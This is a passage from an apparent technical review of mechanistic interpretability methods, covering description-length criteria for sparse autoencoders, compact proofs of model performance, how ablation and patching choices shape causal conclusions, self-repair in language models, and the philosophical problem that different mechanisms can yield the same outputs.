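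They use a toy case to show when a split is worthwhile. Suppose properties A and B are each present in 10% of activations. One dictionary has an element for each property, and both elements are active when both properties are present. A split dictionary has three elements, for A alone, B alone and the two together, so at most one is active at a time. Both dictionaries reconstruct everything perfectly. If an element is active with probability $p$, recording whether it is active takes on average

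$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The table applies this formula to two invented cases.

| A and B occur together in | L0, unsplit | L0, split | Bits, unsplit | Bits, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of activations (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of activations | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

L0 favours the split in both cases and would do so no matter how rarely A and B occurred together, whereas description length favours it only when the combination is common enough to justify its own element.

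Description length also distinguishes the two dictionaries in the earlier example of coloured shapes, which a test of the model's output couldn't do. Suppose there are ten colours and ten shapes, and all 100 combinations are equally common. Naming a colour and a shape takes 6.6 bits, as does naming one of the 100 combinations. But the dictionary of colours and shapes has only 20 vectors, while the dictionary of combinations has 100, so the first has a lower total length even though its L0 is higher.

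If only 15 of the combinations ever occurred, the dictionary of combinations would be shorter in both parts, with 15 vectors and 3.9 bits per message, even if the model's later layers read colour and shape separately. Measuring the description length of activations therefore doesn't resolve the complaint that a dictionary may describe the data rather than the model.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the principle on MNIST, a dataset of images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of various sizes to the same reconstruction error and calculated each one's description length. The widest and sparsest SAEs had elements that looked like whole digits, while the densest had small fragments. An SAE in between had the shortest description, and its elements resembled pen strokes shared by several digits. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small dataset, and strokes are judged to be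 the better units mostly because they look sensible.

A short explanation can also be unreadable. A compressed file is shorter than the original, but nobody can read it. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition they call independent additivity. A person should be able to understand each feature separately, and the explanation of several features together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. Otherwise, the reader of a dictionary with 25,000 features would have to consider more than 300 million pairs.

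### Activations, weights or computation

Some researchers want a short description of the computation that produces the activations, rather than of the activations themselves. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) apply the principle to the weights a network uses on each input. They try to split the network's weights into a sum of vectors in weight space, called parameter components, so that the network uses only a few of them on each input.

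Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition with a separate component for every training input. Each component gives the right output on its own input and is switched off on all others. This "giant lookup table", as they call it, matches every output using one component at a time, and someone could construct it without looking inside the model. Their method excludes such solutions with a demanding ablation test, not by counting the bits in the list of components.

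Bushnaq and colleagues also concede that a short description of the weights used on an input is "merely a proxy measure" for a short description of the computation, which is what they want. Either description can be short when the other is long. Suppose one component reads a single number from the residual stream and passes it to 3,000 neurons with different thresholds, and another component adds up the neurons' outputs. Only two components are active, but the resulting function can be a curve with 3,000 bends. Conversely, the ten neurons that approximated $x^2$ in an earlier example have many weights, but "square the number" describes their computation fairly well. Bushnaq and colleagues say they lack a general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

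A trained network can also spread a simple computation over many weights. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 59, which means finding the remainder when the sum is divided by 59. Earlier researchers had described what the MLP did by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues count this as no understanding of the MLP, because the description is as long as the table of results.

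They found that the layer's 512 neurons fall into groups, and that each group approximates an integral. Each neuron supplies the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles come close to

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here $c$ is a possible answer and $k$ is a frequency, a whole multiple of $2\pi/59$, that differs between groups. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer, so the model gives that answer a high score. This one formula describes what hundreds of neurons compute. Yip and colleagues also used it to put an upper limit on the layer's possible error in time proportional to the number of weights, without running the model on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. They counted a limit as meaningful if it showed that the error was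 smaller than the quantity being approximated, which is a lenient standard.

### Proofs of performance

Yip and colleagues took this test from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The test turns an explanation into a proof that the model reaches at least a certain accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it. Someone who understands the model should be able to skip much of the checking.

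Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models attend more to larger numbers, with the attention weight multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of one in the number, and they copy the number they attend to. The table gives averages over all the models, with operation counts rounded to the nearest power of two.

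| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also treat all numbers well below the largest as a group | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Check nothing | 0 | 0% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It relies on how attention combines tokens. If the model is right on certain simpler sequences, it must also be right on the more complicated ones built from the same numbers. The third proof uses more of what the researchers had learned about the mechanism, but it guarantees a much lower accuracy.

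The guarantees weaken because a proof has to assume the worst about whatever it leaves unexplained. An ordinary ablation might substitute an average, but a proof must allow for the values that would reduce accuracy most. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the attention head's matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst possible combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short reason why small errors in a network don't accumulate. If so, a correct and concise explanation of a large model might never yield a useful proof.

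Proof length is also an odd measure of conciseness for a human reader. Gross and colleagues count the arithmetic operations and leave out the much shorter written argument. Nobody would work through two million operations, so the written argument is the part a person would read. In this toy setting, though, the measure does reflect accurate understanding. Among proofs that relied on the same simplification of attention, the guarantee was tighter for models where the simplification was more accurate.

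Researchers have had to write such proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes a way to generate them from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that uses one set of elements to describe several layers at once. The resulting guarantees are informative for a single MLP layer but still too weak to be informative for a whole model. One source of error is that several elements often feed into the same neuron, whose nonlinear function then mixes their effects.

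The paper penalises this overlap during training. Its experiment used a story-writing model with 33 million parameters and kept only the strongest element at each neuron in the middle layer on each token. With the penalty, this preserved 63% of the performance recovered by the full reconstruction, compared with 10% without it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies automated verification to circuits in vision models to guarantee that a circuit agrees with the model across a whole region of inputs. Even with this guarantee, "smallest circuit" has no single meaning, and the paper formalises several.

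### Trading length for accuracy

If we plot explanations by length and accuracy, some are clearly worse than others. For example, a version of the $2^{21}$ proof without a particular algebraic trick takes about as many operations but guarantees only 34.9% accuracy, so there is no reason to use it. An explanation is on the trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, if no other is better on one measure without being worse on the other. Better understanding moves the curve by making the same accuracy possible at a shorter length. We can't tell from the curve whether 95.3% in $2^{25}$ operations is better than 70.2% in $2^{21}$.

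Length and inaccuracy can both be measured in bits, but adding them one for one gives an absurd result for SAEs. With logarithms to base 2, KL divergence is the number of extra bits per token needed to encode text drawn from the model's predictions using the explanation's predictions instead. An explanation that gave every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would lose at most 15.6 bits per token, while naming 37 active elements takes 370, so the lowest total would come from explaining nothing. Researchers who use SAEs must therefore value a bit of accuracy much more than a bit of length, and the mathematics doesn't determine how much more.

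A general rule that needs no separate message for each input avoids this problem, but its best length still depends on the amount of data. Suppose adding an exception lengthens the rule by 1,000 bits and improves its predictions by 0.001 bits per token. The exception then shortens the combined description of the rule and the data only if the sample has more than a million tokens, even though the model is the same for smaller samples.

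The right point on the curve therefore depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone looking for the main route by which a model reaches an answer can drop many small contributions that an auditor would want to keep. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that one decomposition should let users choose anything from a short, simplified account of the model's computation on an input to a long one that recovers the model's full performance.

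### Simplicity and other merits

People want more from an explanation than brevity and accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws on the philosophy of science to list "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. An explanation must first qualify as mechanistic, which means it must refer to real parts of the model, trace a causal chain from input to output and make predictions that could turn out false. A short formula that only fits the outputs therefore doesn't qualify, however accurate it is.

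Simplicity is one of the three virtues they consider most important for choosing between explanations, and they distinguish three ways to measure it. Parsimony counts the entities in an explanation, as L0 does. Conciseness is description length in bits. Complexity is the length of the shortest program that could generate the explanation. Parsimony is the weakest measure because it counts a very complicated entity the same as a very simple one. They credit the switch from L0 to description length with solving unwanted feature splitting in SAEs, but a toy calculation and a set of handwritten digits are not enough to establish this.

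Another of the three virtues is fruitfulness, or success on data that wasn't available when someone devised the explanation. A dictionary with one element per training example has none. The remaining one, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary: small changes to a good explanation should make it worse. They define this as a local maximum of

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

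where $E$ is the explanation and $k(E)$ its complexity. If $k(E)$ is a length in bits and the logarithm is to base 2, this is the two-part code with its sign reversed, so the hard-to-vary explanations are those that no small edit can shorten overall. They suspect that many SAEs fail this test, because features with little effect on the model's output act as free parameters.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework doesn't specify how to weigh explanatory virtues against each other. They recognise that simplicity and accuracy can conflict, and recommend aiming for the best point on the trade-off curve, but don't explain how to find it. Their test for being hard to vary doesn't identify that point either, because an explanation only has to be better than slight variations of itself, so a short explanation and a much longer one could both pass. They rate compact proofs highly because the method measures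 accuracy and simplicity together and rewards explanations that follow the model's actual mechanism. Both have a stake in the methods they assess, since Ayonrinde helped to develop description-length SAEs and Jaburi contributed to the work on compact proofs. They do acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get informative proofs for much larger models.

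## What do removing and replacing activations show about a feature?

Ablation and activation patching, the usual tests of whether a feature has a causal effect, replace an activation rather than delete it, because the later layers still need a number to compute with. The researcher chooses that number, and the result depends on the choice.

### What to put in its place

In an earlier example, $b$ was 1 for a river's edge and −1 for its bottom, and the model gave "bank" a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 accordingly. Suppose the network instead stores this information as $s = 4 + b$, which is 5 or 3, and the later layers subtract the 4:

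$$P(\text{bank}) = \frac{1}{1 + 9^{-(s-4)}}$$

The table shows the average KL divergence from the original output for four replacements.

| Replacement for $s$ | Question it answers | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation: 0 | What if the later layers receive zero here? | 4.07 |
| Mean ablation: the average, 4 | What if they receive the same typical value every time? | 0.368 |
| Resampling ablation: the value from a random sentence | What if they receive another input's information? | 0.879 |
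| Patching: the value from a sentence with the opposite $b$ | Does this activation carry the difference between these two inputs? | 1.758 |

Zero ablation has by far the largest effect because $s$ is never zero in normal use. The later layers treat 0 as an extreme version of "bottom" and give "bank" a probability of about 0.00015. Mean ablation removes the information about edge and bottom but keeps the offset of 4. Resampling uses only values that the model produces, but half of them are wrong for the sentence. A confident wrong answer raises the loss more than an uncertain one.

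A claim that $s$ is important is incomplete unless the researcher says what replaced it. If $s$ were 4 on every input, it would carry no information about the input, and mean and resampling ablation would have no effect, but zero ablation would still produce a divergence of 3.70.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. The choice of replacement value also affects the size of a circuit. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that with zero ablation, the extracted circuit needed more components to perform well. The paper attributes this to the zeroing of irrelevant components, which can give later, relevant ones an input unlike any they normally receive.

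In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways that replacing a component's activation can damage a model's performance. Deletion removes information about the current input, while spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts it in a state that never occurred in training. To minimize spoofing, they replace the activation with the constant that gives the lowest average loss, which they find by gradient descent. No replacement that ignores the input can give a lower average loss, because the loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constants.

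Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median attention head or MLP, replacing the output with the best constant caused 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. They conclude that most of the damage measured by earlier methods came from spoofing.

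Their method is a good way to measure how much the model needs a component's information on a given task. But the best constant depends on the inputs used to find it, so the result depends on those inputs too, as with the other measures of importance discussed earlier. Patching measures something narrower. If a researcher takes the replacement activation from the same sentence with different names, it still carries everything the two sentences share, so the experiment tests only the difference between them.

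### When removing either part changes nothing

Suppose two signals both equal 1, and one network outputs their maximum while another outputs their minimum. Removing a signal here means setting it to zero.

| Removed | Output, $\max(s_1, s_2)$ | Output, $\min(s_1, s_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| $s_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| $s_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Someone who ablates one signal at a time will conclude that neither matters in the first network. In the second, each signal seems to account for the whole output, so the two effects add up to twice what there is to explain. The mismatch is called an interaction. If $\Delta(S)$ is the drop in output after removing the set $S$, the interaction is

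$$I = \Delta(\{s_1, s_2\}) - \Delta(\{s_1\}) - \Delta(\{s_2\})$$

which is 1 for the maximum and −1 for the minimum. When the network simply adds the two signals, it is zero.

Finding every interaction would require ablating every combination of components, and a hundred components have about $10^{30}$ combinations. Researchers therefore mostly ablate components one at a time or in groups chosen in advance, and can miss redundancy between components.

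Brains have similar redundancy. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement for a short time. Neurons in both halves of a motor area kept up activity that predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Silencing one half alone couldn't have shown that the two were partly redundant. The recovery also showed that the intact half can restore the other, which doesn't happen in the maximum example.

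### Self-repair

Parts of a language model that were inactive before an ablation can also compensate for it. To measure this, researchers use logits, the token scores that the model converts into probabilities. Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7. A component's direct effect is the amount its output adds to a token's logit, with every other component held fixed. Its total effect is the change in the logit when researchers ablate the component and let the later layers respond.

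In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating a layer usually had a smaller total effect than direct effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since an ablation could also disrupt later layers. They gave a language model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a named athlete plays, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 raised the correct answer's logit more than it had before.

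Late MLPs also compensated. They normally lower the logit of the model's preferred token, but they lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that token was removed. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of the network during training and that had earlier been suggested as the reason models learn such backups. McGrath and colleagues leave the cause open.

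They describe self-repair with a simple model, in which a component $x$ normally carries the value $u$ and the output is $x + f$, where

$$f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $u = 1$, removing $x$ leaves the output unchanged because $f$ compensates, and removing $f$ leaves it unchanged because $f$ was already zero. Removing both reduces the output to 0. The network that takes the maximum of two signals gives the same results, but both of its signals are always present, whereas the backup $f$ is zero unless $x$ is disrupted.

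In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect in single attention heads and on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Across a million tokens, many heads in Pythia-1B showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

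Part of this compensation, possibly 30%, came from simple rescaling. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual-stream vector by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the vector makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$, which enlarges everything that remains. If $D$ is the change in the head's direct effect, and no other component responds, the logit changes by

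$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\, D$$

If a logit is 10 and a head contributed 0.5 of it, removing that contribution gives $D = -0.5$. The logit then falls by only 0.31 if $S/S'$ is 1.02, and rises by 0.07 if the ratio is 1.06. Rushing and Nanda found that zero-ablating one head in a smaller Pythia model sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had contributed positively to it. The head was in the last layer, so only the rescaling could have compensated for its removal.

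A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component does little in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues point out that this is a problem for automated methods that use total effect to choose what to ablate, because total effect partly reflects how the network responds to the ablation. These methods still get some signal because the compensation is incomplete.

### How many of the neurons are needed?

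Researchers often support a claim about a group of neurons by showing that removing the group changes the model's answer, while removing random neurons does not. In an example from the interpretability company Goodfire, the model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing a group of 18 neurons changed the answer to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

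In the single-author preprint *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asks how much of such a group is necessary. He selected groups of 12 neurons in smaller models, rather than testing Goodfire's neurons, and intervened on all 4,096 subsets of each group, always at the last token of the prompt. He measured the effect on the answer margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen alternative.

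In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of zeroing each selected neuron separately added up to almost exactly the effect of zeroing them all together. Zeroing the selected neurons also lowered the margin on rephrased questions, and lowered it by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons would seem to be part of how the model identifies capitals.

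Yavuz then replaced the same neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, and the margin barely changed because the neurons had nearly the same values on every question. Their typical magnitude was about 2.5, and they typically differed by only 0.12 from their average on the other questions. The model relied on a nearly constant signal, like the offset of 4 in the river example, and zeroing the neurons removed it.

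The random-neuron control did not detect this because it changes which neurons the researcher zeroes but still replaces their activations with zero. It shows that the selected neurons matter more than others in the same layers, but not that they carry information about Paris. To test that, the researcher has to replace the selected neurons' activations with their values from another question. Yavuz recommends reporting both controls.

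The second study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba (the bridge), then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and kept those that each of three models could answer with a reasonable margin. He ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"), copied the values of 12 selected neurons into the run on the full question, and checked whether the model then ranked the bridge above the correct answer.

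| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flipped by patching 12 selected neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Generated answers that began with the bridge | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Answers flipped by patching 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flipped the answer | 1 to 6 neurons | 1 to 8 neurons | 1 to 7 neurons |
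| Flipped questions with two separate subsets that each sufficed | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had four, eight and seven neurons in the three models. The last row counts questions for which two subsets with no shared neurons could each flip the answer. Yavuz identified these pairs by the margin and didn't check them by generating text.

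Separate sufficient subsets can arise without any backup mechanism. Suppose patching each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3, any four neurons flip the answer, so the group contains three separate sufficient sets. If the margin is 7, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight overlap. Consistent with this, separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and calls the finding exploratory.

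Unlike the neurons in the first study, these had content specific to their question. Intervening on them in the same way in other two-step questions moved the margin by only 9–18% of its original size, compared with 152–189% in their own question. But copying in values from a different two-step question also lowered the margin by 85–92%, so a good part of the effect came from disrupting the correct answer and didn't require the right bridge. Yavuz doesn't claim that the neurons encode only the bridge.

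The experiments used small models, with at most 11 questions per model and one random group per question. The selection method also favoured neurons that have an effect on their own. The results still show that "these 12 neurons change the answer" describes one intervention that is enough to change it. Other researchers have listed all the explanations of very small networks and found more than one that fits, but Yavuz's result concerns subsets of a group he had already chosen.

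### From causal relevance to causal role

One of Hu and colleagues' principles for drawing conclusions about mechanisms is to distinguish causal relevance from causal role. Ablation can show that a component is relevant, but several roles may be compatible with the same result.

In zebra finches, temporarily silencing a certain song region of the brain disrupts singing at once. Permanently destroying the region also disrupts singing, but singing later recovers without it. The immediate disruption therefore doesn't show that only this region can support singing. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits downstream, so it doesn't isolate the region's own contribution.

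Ablating part of a language model resembles temporarily silencing part of a brain, because the remaining weights do not adjust. Spoofing is the closest equivalent of the disturbance that silencing causes downstream, and it makes a component look more important than it is, while self-repair makes it look less important. Imitating a permanent lesion would require retraining the model without the part, but the retrained model might then work differently from the one under study.

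Hu and colleagues want researchers to identify a component's role by stating what operation they think it performs, and working out where and when an intervention should have an effect and which later quantities it should and shouldn't change. The two redundant networks above show why this helps. Ablating one component gives the same outputs in both networks but affects the other component differently. In the network that outputs a maximum, $s_2$ stays at 1 when we remove $s_1$. In the self-repair network, $f$ changes from 0 to 1 when we remove $x$. Recording the other component's activation during the ablation is therefore enough to tell the networks apart.

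Yavuz's first study can be read in the same way. The 12 neurons might carry the name of the right capital, or they might supply a constant that later layers rely on. In either case, zeroing them should lower the margin, and zeroing random neurons should not. Replacing their values with values from other questions should lower the margin only if the neurons carry the capital's name, but doing so barely lowered it.

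In the second study, if the neurons carry the bridge, patching them should raise the logit of "Simba" as well as lower that of "Scar". Across all the questions and models, the bridge's logit typically rose by 4.1 and the answer's fell by 3.7. A stricter test would copy in the neurons' values from the question of where the Eiffel Tower is and check whether the model then answers the *Lion King* question with "France". Interchange interventions apply this kind of test to many pairs of inputs, using a stated algorithm to predict the results.

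### What activates an element and what it does

An SAE element's label usually describes only what activates it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats a feature as the pair of its encoder weights and its dictionary vector, but even the dictionary vector doesn't determine the feature's effect on the output, because that effect also depends on how later layers process the vector.

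*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 2 9B. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. The researchers used a method that ranks elements by how their activity relates to the output. Zeroing the top-ranked element barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Zeroing the element ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that element had been lowering it. The researchers chose this example after their main analysis, as an illustration.

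In general, no amount of data on activations and outputs from ordinary inputs is enough to determine an intervention's effect. Suppose two numbers in an activation are always equal and the later layers read only the second. The first number then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone doesn't affect the output. Ordinary inputs can't reveal this, because they never change one number without the other.

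Researchers with access to the weights can solve this problem by computing the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each number in the activation changes. Guo and colleagues used gradients to predict whether ablating an element would raise or lower the probability of the correct answer, and compared these predictions with those from a linear fit between the element's activity and the output. Across four models, the gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91–97% of cases and the linear fit in 17–35%.

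The second figure is below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the linear fit used only the last token, while the ablation removed the element at every position. Many elements were active only on earlier tokens, so the fit predicted no change for them, which counted as wrong. A linear fit that read all the positions avoided most of this problem but still overstated the effects overall.

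Gradients describe the effects of small changes, and their predictions failed for most elements when the researchers added an element's direction at five times its highest observed activation. Gradients can also give wrong predictions when signals are redundant. If the output is the maximum of two signals, 1 and 0.9, the gradient predicts that removing the larger one will lower the output by 1, but the output falls by only 0.1.

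An element that clearly affects the output may affect it differently in different contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied three types of SAE at one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the same element in many contexts and recorded how the logits of all tokens changed, which gave a vector of changes for each removal. If an element always has the same effect on the output, its vectors point in the same direction.

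The study compared two groups of elements, which it calls value-like and pointer-like. Value-like elements are involved in recalling a fixed fact, in this case which country a city is in. Pointer-like elements are active when the model follows a pattern set by the prompt, such as repeating whatever word came after an earlier sequence. To find them, the study looked for elements active on at least 90% of the examples in one of four tasks, regardless of the specific words.

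The pointer-like elements affected the model's answers. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to groups of words and the model had to give the right label. Removing nine of these elements from a top-k SAE lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on questions the model had answered correctly. Removing nine other elements, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, left accuracy at 93.6% on average. Removing the pointer-like elements reduced performance more than removing the matched ones in all 12 combinations of task and SAE.

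But the elements' effects on the output rarely had a common direction. Of 239 cases (some elements appear in more than one task), the effects all pointed roughly the same way in only three and were confined to a few directions in another three. In 74 cases, the effects were scattered or had no simple structure, and the remaining 159 fitted none of the categories. The researchers chose the thresholds for these categories themselves, so the 159 cases are better read as undecided than as scattered.

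One would expect this of an element that helps with copying. It has to raise the logit of "apple" when the word to copy is "apple", and the logit of "car" when the word is "car". Its role may be the same both times, but it has no fixed effect on the output. For the same reason, adding a constant amount of it is unlikely to control the model reliably.

Value-like elements had somewhat more regular effects. Depending on the type of SAE, between 14% and 36% of those with enough data had effects confined to a few directions, but only 25 of 10,632 had effects in a single consistent direction. For example, removing an element for France may raise the probability of other countries in one sentence and of other languages in another.

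Activity and effect can also agree well. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited road images to turn a green light red, or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and found the SAE elements that responded most. Directly increasing these elements tended to change the planned braking in the direction their response to the edit suggested. The test used only strongly responding elements and measured only braking, for which the expected direction was clear. In a language model, an element can affect tens of thousands of tokens, and its label seldom specifies which should become more likely.

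## If two explanations fit the same behaviour, can both be right?

Much of the evidence so far relies on the inference that if an explanation reproduces a network's outputs, it describes how the network produces them. This inference can fail because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. A clock can show the right time whether a spring, a battery or a falling weight turns its hands, and nobody can tell which by watching the hands. Comparing outputs is still useful, because a wrong account of a mechanism will often get some of them wrong.

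Philosophers of science distinguish how-possibly explanations, which describe a mechanism that could produce the behaviour, from how-actually explanations, which describe the mechanism that does. For example, "it has a spring inside" is a how-possibly explanation of a device's behaviour until someone opens the case and finds the spring driving it. Matching the device's outputs shows that a mechanism is possible, and whether it shows any more depends on how many other mechanisms would also match.

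### A machine that looks everything up

Philosophers and psychologists argued about this inference long before anyone applied it to language models. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation on any subject without thinking.

People can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour. In principle, a large team of programmers could list every conversation in which one party's remarks make sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores this list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its next line. After the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types its fourth line.

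The machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge typed, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, so two systems could behave alike in every possible conversation even though only one is intelligent.

The simplified bracket models described earlier failed on unfamiliar strings, so testing them on more varied inputs was enough to expose them. No conversation within the hour would reveal how Block's machine works, so someone has to look inside it or ask the programmers.

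One objection is that the list would be impossibly long. Block considers a rough estimate of 100 sentences per conversation and $10^{15}$ choices for each, which gives $10^{1500}$ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a definition of intelligence.

This answer is less useful to someone studying a real language model, whose few billion weights couldn't store such a list. But anyone who rejects the lookup table for this reason is already relying on the system's size, which is a fact about its inside. Block similarly argues that a definition of intelligence is no longer about behaviour alone if it requires the system to avoid an exponentially growing search. And ruling out the complete table still leaves every mechanism that would fit in the available space.

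An explanation that only matches outputs may also explain nothing. Green reports the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that psychological theories must do more than map inputs to outputs. Otherwise, someone could explain how people answer questions by proposing a "question-answering function" that maps every question to its answer.

### Same answers, different steps

Fodor distinguished weak from strong equivalence between programs in *Psychological Explanation* (1968). Two programs are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input. They are strongly equivalent if they also go through corresponding intermediate states in the same order. Rosenberg and Mackintosh (1974) took part in an early debate about the distinction.

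The philosopher David Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, illustrates this with an example from another philosopher, Owen Flanagan. A computer outputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. The rule "output $n$" fits the first five results and fails on the sixth. A longer rule fits all six:

$$(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5) + n$$

It also predicts 727 for the input 7. Even if this and all its other predictions come true, the programmer might still have written the last step as $+(2n - n)$, so that the computer doubles $n$ and then subtracts $n$. No input can distinguish this from $+n$, whereas another input was enough to rule out "output $n$".

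Flanagan would accept both rules as genuine explanations of the computer's behaviour. Buller objects that the rules are incompatible accounts of the states the computer goes through, so at most one can be true.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed choosing between weakly equivalent theories of human thought by comparing how hard different problems are. For example, researchers could rank arithmetic problems by how many steps a proposed program needs, then rank them again by how long people take or how often they make mistakes. If the program needs the most steps for the problems people find easiest, people probably don't use that program.

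Buller thinks most of this evidence can't settle the matter. Errors can't distinguish weakly equivalent programs, because errors are outputs and these programs produce the same outputs. Researchers can ask people to think aloud, but Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found in 1977 that people often misreport what influenced their responses. In their experiments, people who had only read a description of the situation gave the same accounts as those who had been in it. Even an accurate report, such as "I applied a rule of logic", leaves out the smaller steps involved in applying the rule.

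Buller argues that the time taken to solve a problem is evidence about a program's steps only if each type of computational state corresponds to a type of brain state. Otherwise, the same step could take a different amount of time on each occasion. He therefore wants researchers to study the program and the brain together.

Interpretability researchers can record every activation and repeat a run exactly, so they don't need to infer intermediate states from reports or timing. But the recordings don't solve the problem by themselves, because activations are unlabelled numbers, and researchers still have to work out which numbers represent which steps.

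### Every explanation of a very small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation of a network's behaviour meets the field's usual criteria. Borrowing a term from statistics, they call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given set of criteria. They used networks small enough that they could list a large share of the possible explanations and check each one.

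Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. To explain this network, a researcher has to say which logic gates it uses as intermediate steps and which neurons carry them out. Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies common in the field.

One strategy, "where-then-what", started by looking for circuits. It ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted and kept those that always gave the right answer. It then searched for ways to assign each neuron a logic gate consistent with its activations.

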